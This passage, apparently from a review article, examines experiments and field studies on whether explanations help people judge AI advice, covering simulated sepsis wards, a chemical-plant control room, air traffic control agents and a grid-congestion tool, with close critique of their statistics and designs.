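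The tree has an advantage in this task because a reader can predict the car's next move by starting at the top, answering a few questions about the traffic and following the branches. With text, she must first find the relevant sentence. The policy was also small, with at most three questions on any path. A tree for an agent with dozens of inputs could be too large to follow during a shift.

The tree and the code had less of an advantage over the simplified text among participants with little computer science experience, and only 46 participants reported any background in the field. One participant without a programming background called the code "functionally useless". The study also tested the effect of first impressions. In the opening video, some participants saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, though both videos came from the same policy. Those who saw the crash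 had a more negative attitude towards the car but predicted its behaviour just as well.

### Whether trust rose where it was deserved

Several experiments found that explanations increase trust, but most cannot show that the trust was warranted. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2019), people saw a graph of how well a game-playing agent handles the current situation, information on how it would perform in similar ones, and a written summary. Their trust in the agent and their acceptance of it rose significantly compared with people who saw no explanation. This display is promising because it describes the agent's competence and could warn people of its weak spots. If it did, trust should fall in the situations the agent handles badly, but an average increase cannot show whether that happened.

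In the coffee experiment by Singh and colleagues, people who saw the generated images gave higher trust ratings (p = 0.034), although the robot had failed in all four scenarios they watched. They may have had a good reason, since a robot is easier to work with when its failures are understandable. They may also have been rating the helpful images rather than the robot, because at least one question was about "the tool". Either way, the higher ratings are not evidence that people would know when to rely on the robot.

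*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) directly measured how much people relied on advice. The 286 online participants answered multiple-choice questions that required common sense, with suggestions from a virtual assistant. The assistant was not a reinforcement-learning agent, and the researchers wrote its suggestions and explanations. Each of seven groups saw a different type of explanation, such as decision trees, feature scores, probabilities, similar past cases or counterfactuals. An eighth group saw none. Five of the 14 suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong.

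No type of explanation significantly changed how often people answered correctly, how much they trusted the assistant, or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. With about 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in the acceptance of wrong suggestions. The design also made a large effect unlikely, because whenever the assistant was wrong, the researchers gave it an explanation that supported the wrong answer. People then had to spot the error from their own knowledge, as they would have without an explanation. Explanations of a real agent's bad decisions can be just as coherent as the ones in this study.

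People's ratings were again a poor guide to their performance. Those who found the assistant more explainable also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.56), but explainability correlated only weakly with correct answers (0.15). The weaker correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people, although Silva and colleagues describe it as strong because it is statistically significant.

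Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested ADESSE, a program that explains advice from a reinforcement-learning agent, using a real agent. In their game, 28 people drove a taxi around a city divided into a grid, and the agent suggested where to go next. ADESSE displays a map of expected demand, with arrows showing what the agent would do in every location. Darker arrows mark places where the choice matters more. ADESSE also lists the inputs that most influenced the demand forecast. Each participant played 12 moves with this display and 12 with a set of five saliency maps, in random order.

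With ADESSE, people were more satisfied and took about a quarter less time per move. They also earned more, 98.2 points against 90.2. Schleibaum and colleagues list the higher reward among their main findings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Nobody played without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether ADESSE is better than the advice alone. Five separate maps for every move are also a weak baseline. The team recorded how often players followed the advice, but the main results do not include this figure or separate good advice from bad. Players who earned more may have followed good suggestions more often, or may have used the demand map to plan their own routes.

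The best evidence for deserved trust comes from Solomon and colleagues' experiment with updated agents. At the end, participants chose whether to play one more round themselves or let the agent play it, with a bonus that depended on the score. Among people who had seen the boards with the largest differences, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. The evidence that these boards increased delegation is weaker, because people who had seen them handed over control more often than people who had seen random boards, but not significantly more often than the other two groups.

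### From paid novices to trained operators

Most of the explanations that worked directly showed people what they were asked about. Clips of behaviour helped them recognise a goal, an image of the expected scene helped them find what had changed, and a tree helped them work out the next action. Saliency maps had no such direct link to a goal, so people had to supply the reasoning themselves. Failure with novices is weak evidence that a display will fail with trained operators, who may be better at supplying that reasoning. An operator knows, for instance, that a high pressure reading matters more when the flow is low, so she may learn something from a bar chart that means nothing to a student.

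An explanation that helps novices may not help operators. Participants in the game by Anderson and colleagues did worst when the agent acted against their intuition, and operators have stronger intuitions, formed over years of work. Theis and colleagues found in their review that causal information can make people with experience of a field less accurate. In the experiment on formats, the benefit of a tree or of code depended on the reader's background. Nurses, pilots and process engineers learn to read different kinds of charts, so a format that suits one profession may not suit another.

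The games also leave out much of what makes supervision difficult. Participants had one task and knew they would be asked about it. In the coffee experiment, they also knew that the robot had failed. An operator usually has to notice the failure first, among hundreds of routine decisions and while doing other work. If an agent makes one serious error in 500 actions, its operator may go weeks without seeing one, and may have stopped opening the explanations by the time one occurs. The sessions lasted between 14 minutes and two hours, which is too short to show whether operators keep using the explanations.

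Lay participants also have less at stake than operators. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that their participants may not have felt the consequences of a crash in a simulated car, which could be why none of the formats affected trust. A doctor responsible for a patient may check an explanation more carefully than someone paid a few dollars for a survey. She may also ignore it and follow standard practice, because that is easier to defend if the patient dies.

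Game experiments with novices are most useful for screening displays before testing them with operators. Online participants are cheap and plentiful, while a control room may have only a few dozen operators. If novices are confident but no more accurate than chance, as they were with the SARFA maps, developers have good reason to revise the display or to show that operators' professional knowledge lets them avoid the same mistakes. If novices do well, developers can repeat the test with operators, using realistic alarms, rare errors and the time limits of the job.

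## Experiments in simulated wards and control rooms

An intensive-care doctor usually has her own view of the right dose before she sees an agent's advice, and she weighs any explanation against that view. Researchers at Imperial College London tested how doctors respond, first with patient records on a laptop and then at the bedside of a mannequin. Another group ran a similar experiment in a simulated chemical plant, mostly with students.

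### Prescribing with and without an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors advice from the AI Clinician, which picks sepsis doses by patient group. The doctors had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each saw 16 patients, including four for practice, on a screen that resembled a hospital record, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

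Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, the screen showed only the patient's data. Another added a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same group. The remaining two added the agent's recommended doses, either alone or with a list of five inputs as an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose. The table shows how far the average dose differed from the dose chosen without any added information.

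| Added information | Change in fluid (ml/h) | Change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| Agent's advice | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| Agent's advice with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The agent's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but explaining the advice did not make it more influential. Doctors took 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

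The sizes of the changes should be read with caution because the researchers counted a difference in either direction as positive. Even two groups of doctors who had seen the same information would therefore appear to differ. This probably explains how a change of 70 ml/h can have a p-value of 0.872. Nagendran and colleagues also conclude that the agent influenced doctors more than their peers did, but the evidence is weak. One change was statistically significant and the other was not, but this does not show that the two changes differ. The peer chart also showed a spread of doses, whereas the agent gave a single number that a doctor could simply adopt.

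The AI Clinician groups patients by similarity, so the program's explanation listed the five inputs for which the patient's values were closest to the group's averages. At best, such a list explains why the agent put the patient in that group, but not why it recommends a particular dose for the group.

The list may not even explain the grouping. Suppose a patient's sodium is normal and exactly matches her group's average, while her lactate is very high and somewhat above the group's already high average. Sodium would rank above lactate. But if sodium is normal in almost every group, it does not distinguish her group from the others, whereas her high lactate may have kept her out of a healthier one. Several doctors commented that the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible, which is understandable if the list contained inputs like sodium in this example. The experiment is therefore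 good evidence against this particular list, but much weaker evidence about explanations that address the dose.

Doctors also gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.22 among those still in training and 1.97 among consultants. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so a survey would not have identified the doctors whose prescriptions came closest to the agent's. Enthusiasm for AI before the experiment did not significantly predict how closely doctors followed the advice either.

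### Why influence is not improvement

Doctors have no agreed correct dose for a sepsis patient, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how much the advice changed the prescribed dose, but not whether the new dose was better.

An average shift can also hide whether an explanation helps doctors follow the agent more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Suppose the agent is right for half of the patients, and a recommendation without an explanation shifts doctors' decisions by 90 ml/h whether it is right or wrong. A good explanation might increase the shift to 120 ml/h when the agent is right and reduce it to 60 ml/h when it is wrong. The average would still be 90 ml/h, so the explanation would appear to have no effect. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody knows which of the recommendations for its 24 patients were right.

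The same problem affects another finding. Doctors' prescriptions varied more when the recommended dose was higher than they usually chose, and less when it was lower. Hospitals often hope that decision support will reduce differences between doctors, but agreement on a lower dose is an improvement only if that dose is right.

Researchers can test the value of an explanation more directly when they know which advice is bad. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In another experiment they cite, which used a general task, explanations made advice more influential, but poor explanations had as much effect as good ones. Participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

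### A ward round with unsafe advice

For their second experiment, the Imperial College researchers built a simulated ward and wrote the bad advice themselves. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that 38 intensive-care physicians each visited six simulated sepsis patients and made 228 decisions in total. The room contained a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse.

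The physician first examined the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then showed the recommended doses with their explanations, and she answered the same questions again. Finally, she said whether she would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses. This question separates doses she merely would not have chosen from doses she considers dangerous.

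Of the 228 recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaking, infected heart valves. In a pilot, doctors from the team's own research group agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, but about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts cases in which the physician did not stop the recommendation but asked for senior help. A senior colleague would probably have rejected such extreme doses. However, the abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, which excludes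 requests for help. Physicians asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so including those requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%.

The mix of cases also made the task easier than real supervision. One recommendation in three was unsafe, and the team had told the physicians that the system was untested on current patients, so the physicians had good reason to be alert. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians stopped the same shares as in the experiment, they would stop about 8 unsafe and 287 safe recommendations in every 1,000. Stopping a safe dose may be right if the physician has a better one in mind. But if operators interrupted an agent this often, mostly over safe recommendations, it would save them little work, and they might well become less careful.

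The physicians' own prescriptions were less reassuring than their decisions to stop the machine. After seeing the advice, they changed their dose in 105 of the 228 cases. The influence score, which measures how far a person moves from their initial dose towards the advised one as a share of the gap between them, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The average change in vasopressor was 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, at least partly because the unsafe doses were much further from what physicians had planned. A physician could thus stop the machine from giving its dose and still move her own dose towards it. A study that recorded only whether physicians stopped the machine would miss this influence.

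Asking colleagues for a second opinion provided some protection against unsafe advice. In at least one case, the advice clearly shifted the prescriptions of the group as a whole, but the shift was no longer apparent when the researchers excluded physicians who had asked for a second opinion. Physicians with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for one 70% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. As a result, junior physicians stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians 91%. A junior doctor on a night shift would lose this protection if no senior colleague were available.

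Colleagues can also persuade physicians to accept unsafe recommendations. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had wanted to stop the unsafe dose but then let it go ahead. The rate is very uncertain with only two such cases, but an experiment with one person in front of a screen could not have revealed the problem.

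### What the physicians looked at

The screen at the bedside showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much higher the action value of the recommended dose was than that of the alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality that the agent predicted after a change in dose
- the five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced the agent during training

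The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the recordings from the 19 physicians whose glasses worked properly. They measured attention by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

Unsafe advice attracted more attention. The whole screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, an increase of 37% (p = 0.002). The researchers attribute almost all of this increase to the recommendation itself. The average for the explanations rose from 75 to 94 fixations, but the difference is not clear because the 95% confidence intervals (59 to 90 and 77 to 111) overlap.

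The average still rose by a quarter, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably, so this result does not show that physicians ignored the explanations when they needed them most. The 19 physicians also included a smaller share of senior doctors than the full group (32% compared with 55%), so they may not represent it well.

Physicians also did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They seem to have compared the recommended dose with what they already knew about the patient, without investigating how the agent had gone wrong. This is a sensible way to catch an extreme dose, because a physician doesn't need an explanation to see that a patient with high blood pressure should not get much more of a drug that raises it. It may work less well for moderately wrong doses,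 which this experiment did not test.

Attention is also hard to interpret. Relative to the space each explanation took up, the past cases drew the most attention of the four, about six times what chance would predict, and the list of inputs drew the least, about three times. Yet physicians rated the past cases lowest for usefulness, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. The past cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a bar chart. The ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four explanations. Ratings and eye movements may therefore measure different things, and neither shows that an explanation changed a decision.

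### Whether the explanations protected anyone

The ward simulation cannot show how much the explanations contributed to the 83%, because every recommendation came with them. Physicians might have stopped as many unsafe doses, or more, if they had seen only the numbers. The four explanations always appeared together, so a benefit could not have been traced to any one of them.

The explanations for a given patient were also the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not use them to tell when the agent was wrong. A real agent's comparison of action values and predicted mortality would depend on the dose it recommended. These might have exposed a dangerous dose, for instance by showing an implausibly large drop in mortality, or made it more convincing. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge the problem and outline a better experiment with six conditions, in which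 safe and unsafe advice would each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

The simulation was more realistic than a laptop experiment but still easier than a real shift. Physicians had no time limit and averaged 5.4 minutes per patient. They made one decision per patient, so they could not see the response to one dose before choosing the next. They also had to prescribe exact doses, whereas intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the drugs. An agent that recommends doses would change this division of work, and the nurse might be the first to notice a bad recommendation.

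### An advice panel in a simulated chemical plant

In a control room, unlike a ward, a fault can set off dozens of alarms within minutes. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared people who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with and without an AI panel. The paper describes the 47 participants as students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. *Managing the unexpected*, by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), analyses the experiment with 92 volunteers in four groups, and describes them as mainly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. The volunteers' average age was 25. The results are therefore more relevant to trainees than to experienced operators.

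Two programs ran behind the panel. The first was a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that experts build from their knowledge of the plant. It detected a developing fault, sometimes before the first alarm, and selected the steps to deal with it. If a step required an exact setting, such as the power of a pump, a reinforcement-learning agent calculated the value. The diagram also gave a range for each setting, and the panel showed the agent's value only if it fell within that range. Otherwise, the operator saw only the range. This safeguard is useful because it checks the agent against an independent model that people can inspect.

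The panel displayed the cause of the fault, a shortened procedure and the recommended setting. The comparison group had no panel but had the same screens, which included a full procedure for every alarm.

Amazu and colleagues compared 21 people with the panel and 21 without it on three faults:

| Fault | Significant differences with the panel |
|---|---|
| Pressure control in the methanol tank fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
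| The tank's main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate pump setting, milder consequences |
| Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms | More alarms acknowledged |

The panel clearly helped participants recover faster from the first two faults. Their overall performance scores also improved, but the researchers based those scores on recovery time, so they are little additional evidence. The panel made almost no measurable difference in the third and hardest case, where participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague repaired the cooling system. Error rates did not differ significantly for any of the three faults.

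Prioritising alarms, a much simpler aid than the AI panel, may have helped more during the alarm flood. The experiment also compared two groups without the panel, one with prioritised alarms and one without. The group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the plant under control for longer (p = 0.002). The result for errors could be due to chance, because the researchers ran about 30 tests for each pair of groups and reported no correction. The comparison still suggests that an overloaded operator may gain more from seeing fewer messages than from having another panel to read.

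The improvements for the first two faults cannot be credited to explanation, because the panel gave people the cause, the steps to take and the value to enter together, and someone following a shorter list of steps will finish sooner anyway. Testing whether the stated cause helped would have required a group that saw the steps and the value but not the cause. The cause also explained the plant rather than the agent. An operator who reads that the nitrogen supply has failed learns why she has to adjust the pump, but not why the agent chose one setting over another.

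Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier nuclear-plant experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system reduced errors and decision time by 25%. That system used fixed rules, so such gains do not require reinforcement learning.

The panel may also have reduced operators' situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system improved performance and reduced mental workload, but that situation awareness may fall as people come to depend on its guidance. The paper by Abbas and colleagues describes lower situation awareness with the panel in its analysis and discussion, but higher situation awareness in its conclusion. It is also inconsistent about overall performance, which it reports as better without the panel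 in one place and better with it in another. The paper averages each person's results over all three faults, which makes it harder to see where the panel helped.

People who found the panel easier to understand tended to have better situation awareness. This could mean that explanations help operators follow events, or that people who were following events found the explanations easier. It could also be a coincidence, because the study compared dozens of measures and only about 25 people used the panel. The researchers highlighted correlations above 0.4, and in a group of that size, about one in 20 pairs of unrelated measures would correlate that strongly by chance.

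The plant experiment also could not measure over-reliance, because the researchers treated the agent's settings as optimal and did not deliberately include bad advice. Eye tracking showed that people with the panel looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the full procedure, though some checked the suggestions against the procedure. Checking only slowed them down as long as the advice was good, but they would have been the most likely to notice if the diagram had misidentified the fault.

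## Observation of clinicians, air traffic controllers and grid operators

Experiments can measure how much advice changes the dose a doctor chooses, but they can't show why she accepts one part of a recommendation and rejects another. To find out, researchers have watched intensive-care clinicians, air traffic controllers and operators of the Dutch power grid use a tool and asked them to think aloud. Only the clinicians worked with a reinforcement-learning agent.

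### The AI Clinician Explorer

Sivaraman and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician on the records of 18,143 sepsis patients and built an interface for it, the AI Clinician Explorer. The user steps through a patient's stay in four-hour intervals and sees vital signs and laboratory results as line charts, with abnormal values in red. For each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, one grid shows the value the agent assigns to it and another shows how often doctors chose it for patients in the same state. The grids showed that the agent often rates several treatments almost equally, which a single recommended dose would hide.

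Another chart lists the inputs that matter most, but it does not explain the dose. For each of the agent's 750 patient groups, the team trained a separate model to predict whether a patient belongs to it, then applied SHAP, which computes Shapley values, to that model. The chart therefore explains the separate model's predictions, which only approximate the agent's grouping. The team noted that this combination of model and SHAP gave simpler and more clinically sensible charts than the alternatives, but that does not make the charts more faithful to the agent's grouping.

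The 24 participants treated sepsis in the intensive-care units of a large American hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior group. In a video call of 20 to 50 minutes, each participant saw four real patients from the records and decided whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the fluid and the vasopressor. The patients came in random order, but everyone saw the displays in the same order:

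1. no advice
2. the recommended doses as text
3. the text with the SHAP chart
4. the text with a bar chart of five treatments, ranked by the agent's values and coloured by how often doctors had chosen each

The team deliberately picked moments when the agent's recommendation differed from what doctors most often did for patients in that state.

### More useful, but no more persuasive

On seven-point scales, participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than as text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. However, the displays made no significant difference to participants' ratings of their confidence in the treatment they had chosen. Everyone saw the plain text first, so some of the improvement may reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

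Explanations made the work seem harder. Participants rated cases 1.08 points more difficult when they saw the treatment chart than when they received no advice. One physician had assumed that the agent relied on central venous pressure, but the SHAP chart listed a kidney measurement instead, and the physician spent extra effort guessing where the recommendation came from.

Clinicians chose the same combination as the agent in about 42% of decisions with advice, regardless of the display, and in 33% without advice. With only 24 decisions per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the 33% runs from about 18% to 53%, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Agreement is also a poor measure of influence, because for two of the four patients, most attending physicians who saw no advice chose what the agent recommended.

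In a second comparison, participants made the same choice as the majority of attending physicians in 63% of decisions without advice and in 50% with it. This suggests that the advice drew people away from usual practice, but the 63% is inflated. The researchers took the majority from the decisions made without advice, with about four physicians per patient, so those physicians' own choices count towards the 63%.

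### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and relying

The transcripts are more informative than the agreement rates. The researchers coded what participants said about each recommendation and found four patterns of behaviour. The table counts the three decisions each participant made with advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions not influenced | Partly influenced | Changed fully to match the advice |
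|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rely | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Clinicians chose the same treatment as the agent in about 30 of the 72 decisions, but its advice fully changed their minds in only 12. They would probably have chosen most of the matching treatments anyway.

The seven clinicians who ignored the advice were already sure of their plan. Some said a conflicting recommendation made them doubt the plan, but they did not change it. The three in the "consider" group followed a recommendation completely when they were unsure and dismissed it when they were sure.

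The twelve negotiators treated a recommendation as several separate proposals. Some accepted the fluid but not the vasopressor, or the reverse. One physician who agreed with the general plan was glad to leave the exact amount of fluid to the agent. Another did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Negotiators were more open to unexpected advice when the patient seemed stable. They also rated the advice as more useful than the other participants did (4.6 points against 2.8).

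The explanations had mixed effects on these negotiations. One clinician planned to restart a vasopressor but switched to fluid after seeing in the treatment chart that few doctors had done so. The chart showed both other doctors' habits and the agent's values, and the clinician was responding to both. Another clinician rejected a recommendation because the SHAP chart did not show why a low kidney measurement should favour fluid over a vasopressor. The chart could not have shown this, because it only described the patient's group.

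Both clinicians who always accepted some part of the advice were attending physicians. One of them, despite more than ten years in intensive care, took a treatment's higher score to mean that patients who received it had done better. The score is the agent's estimate of future reward, and a clearer label might have prevented the misreading.

The four patterns may not be stable types of people. Participants disregarded the advice in 45 of 72 decisions (62.5%). If each of the 24 participants had a 62.5% chance of disregarding each recommendation, about six would disregard all three by chance, close to the seven observed. It is therefore safer to use the patterns to describe how clinicians handle single recommendations than to sort clinicians into types.

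Thinking aloud also reveals only the influences that people notice and mention. In the simulated ward, physicians could reject a dangerous dose and still move their own dose towards it. Someone in the "ignore" group might have done the same without knowing it. A small change would not have shown up in this study because participants chose only a direction for each drug.

### Why the clinicians objected

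Clinicians found several faults in the agent that its developers could act on. The third of its five fluid levels was only 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". This level is probably so low because many recorded steps involved little fluid. Clinicians also said they would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they check after an hour or two whether it is working.

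Eleven participants wanted information that the agent did not have. They would have raised the patient's legs or used ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. An explanation of the agent's inputs could show that the agent lacked these test results, but it cannot replace the tests.

Eight participants expected the agent to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluid first and a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. When it recommended a vasopressor first, some dismissed the advice as nonsense because it was unusual. The advice may have been sound, since Sivaraman and colleagues note that some evidence supports giving vasopressors early, but Ji and colleagues found that similar recommendations can be based on only a handful of patients. The explanations gave the clinicians little help in judging whether the advice was good.

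Most participants trusted or doubted all of the agent's advice to the same degree, whatever type of patient they were treating. They saw only three recommendations and no outcomes, so they had little chance to learn where the agent is reliable. Several said that a credible clinical trial would affect their trust more than anything on the screen.

### What part of a recommendation is worth

Negotiating seems a sensible way to use uncertain advice, and Sivaraman and colleagues consider it the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. However, the agent's values do not support it. Each value belongs to a complete combination of doses now, followed by the agent's own choices at every later step. An invented example shows what can go wrong:

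| Treatment now | Value if the agent's policy follows | Value if doctors' usual practice follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid and vasopressor (the advice) | 60 | 44 |
| Vasopressor only | 45 | 40 |
| Fluid only | 40 | 38 |
| Neither | 50 | 48 |

A doctor who had planned to give neither drug might accept the fluid alone as a compromise, which is the worst option in the table. Ignoring the discount, the chance of survival is 70% with fluid alone, 75% with neither drug and 80% with both. When two treatments work together, giving only one can be worse than giving neither.

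The last column shows a second problem. If doctors return to their usual practice after this step, following the advice now gives a 72% chance of survival and giving neither drug gives 74%. The recommendation is best only if the ward keeps following the agent. A dashboard could show this column as well. The value of action a in state s, if doctors then treat the patient as usual, is

Q_d(s, a) = r + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_d(s′)

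where r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each, and V_d is the value of that state under doctors' usual practice. The hospital records supply both the transition probabilities and the doctors' usual doses, although the result would inherit all the weaknesses of the model.

The agent's values do not reflect short delays, because the records keep only the highest dose in each four-hour step. A vasopressor that starts two hours late therefore counts as the same action as one that starts immediately. A doctor who gives fluid first and waits may think she is departing from the advice, even though the agent's data would record her as following it.

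Partial acceptance also complicates clinical trials. If doctors follow some parts of the advice and postpone others, a trial measures the effect of that mixture rather than of the agent's policy. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a future system compare starting two treatments together with starting one after the other. They also suggest that it recommend a general strategy, such as fluid without vasopressor, unless the exact dose is known to affect survival.

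### Air traffic controllers watching two agents

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It develops agents that propose clearances (instructions to change an aircraft's altitude or heading). *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from sessions in which controllers watched two of these agents manage a simulated sector and commented aloud. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one clearance at a time. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to plan whole routes for several aircraft together. Neither is a reinforcement-learning agent.

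For a selected aircraft, the display highlights the other traffic that limits where that aircraft can safely go. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and Hawk marks any that might break this limit. Falcon's display also draws the planned routes. Both displays list recent clearances.

The highlighting helped controllers find a fault. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". If the aircraft were 10 nautical miles apart, the faster one would need 25 minutes to come within 5 miles. Without the highlighting, controllers might still have noticed that Hawk was overcautious, but they would have had to guess which aircraft was the cause.

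The display helped less when Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers thought could have resumed its own navigation. They recognised this as excessive control but could not work out why it happened.

Controllers appreciated Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to interpret than Hawk's behaviour, partly because Falcon's set of relevant aircraft can grow quickly. If one aircraft restricts a second and the second restricts a third, Falcon plans all three together. A controller may then have to follow several routes at once to judge one clearance.

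Controllers trusted the agents less after seeing them repeat a mistake. They also judged the agents by professional standards, and Procter and colleagues note that controllers may distrust even a safe, transparent agent if its style of control falls short of those standards. The sessions do not establish whether this distrust was well calibrated. Controllers only watched, so nobody recorded which clearances they would have accepted, and no group watched without the displays.

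The study supports highlighting aircraft as a display format, but it does not test feature attribution for a learned policy. Hawk's highlighted aircraft come directly from a separation rule. A neural network has no such list, so a program would have to estimate which aircraft mattered, for instance by occlusion. Controllers could find that estimate reasonable even if the network had based its decision on something else.

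### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

GridOptions, which offers grid operators several plans to relieve overloaded lines, is further along than either of these systems because a control room already uses it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator. Its own developers call it "one of the first", which is a safer claim. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found related tools for reconfiguring networks partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States.

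The main paper on the tool is by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, most of whom work for the Dutch grid operator TenneT. The first version covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Operators can change how lines connect at these substations, which redirects the current and costs little compared with paying power plants to change their output. The program finds plans in several steps:

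1. It calculates the approximate load on every line for each permitted configuration and hour of the next day, including how the grid would cope if any one component failed.
2. It keeps configurations that avoid overloads for long periods.
3. It assigns random weights to five goals, such as low loads and few switching actions, finds the best sequence of configurations for those weights, and repeats this with other weights.
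4. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. It recalculates the loads for these plans using the simulator that operators already rely on.

The dashboard compares the plans hour by hour, showing each plan's highest load, with and without a component failure, and the number of substations to change. Yellow and red mark hours that exceed warning levels. Operators can see what each plan is expected to do, but not how the program found it. They can also check the advice by inspecting the loads on individual lines. Doctors who are given an unusual sepsis dose have no similar way to check it.

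Simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. In TenneT's first deployment, the tool checks a fixed shortlist of plans against the next day's forecast. Developers update the list periodically, for example once a month, after reviewing new plans with operators. Generating new plans every day would have taken too long, and operators would have had to understand an unfamiliar set each evening before they could use it safely. The shortlist makes the advice easier to understand because the plans change less often, but the tool may miss a better plan that is not on the list. Designers of a reinforcement-learning agent could make the same trade-off by restricting it to actions that operators have studied in advance.

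### What the grid operators reported

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators worked through 11 small tasks and scored an average of 90 out of 100. Nobody failed a task, and four of them needed no help. Their average score for trust in AI tools was a moderate 69.2. They were neutral about relying on AI and disagreed about how much transparency they needed.

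Three of the operators then completed realistic tasks on their own. They gave the tool 91.7 out of 100 for usability and rated their workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of the three for doing especially well in the first test, and none of the tasks involved the time pressure of an emergency.

The evaluation shows that trained operators can use the interface, but not whether they choose better plans with it, because the success score only records whether they completed the steps. The evaluation also included no poor recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that giving operators a choice of plans reduces over-reliance therefore remains untested, even for this tool. TenneT could test it by adding some plans with hidden weaknesses to a training exercise and recording whether operators notice the weaknesses.

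In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows exactly which switches to change, because they already knew. This saves time while the shortlist stays the same, but after an update, operators who skip the drawing could miss that a familiar-looking plan now uses different switches.

### Two half-shifts with the operators

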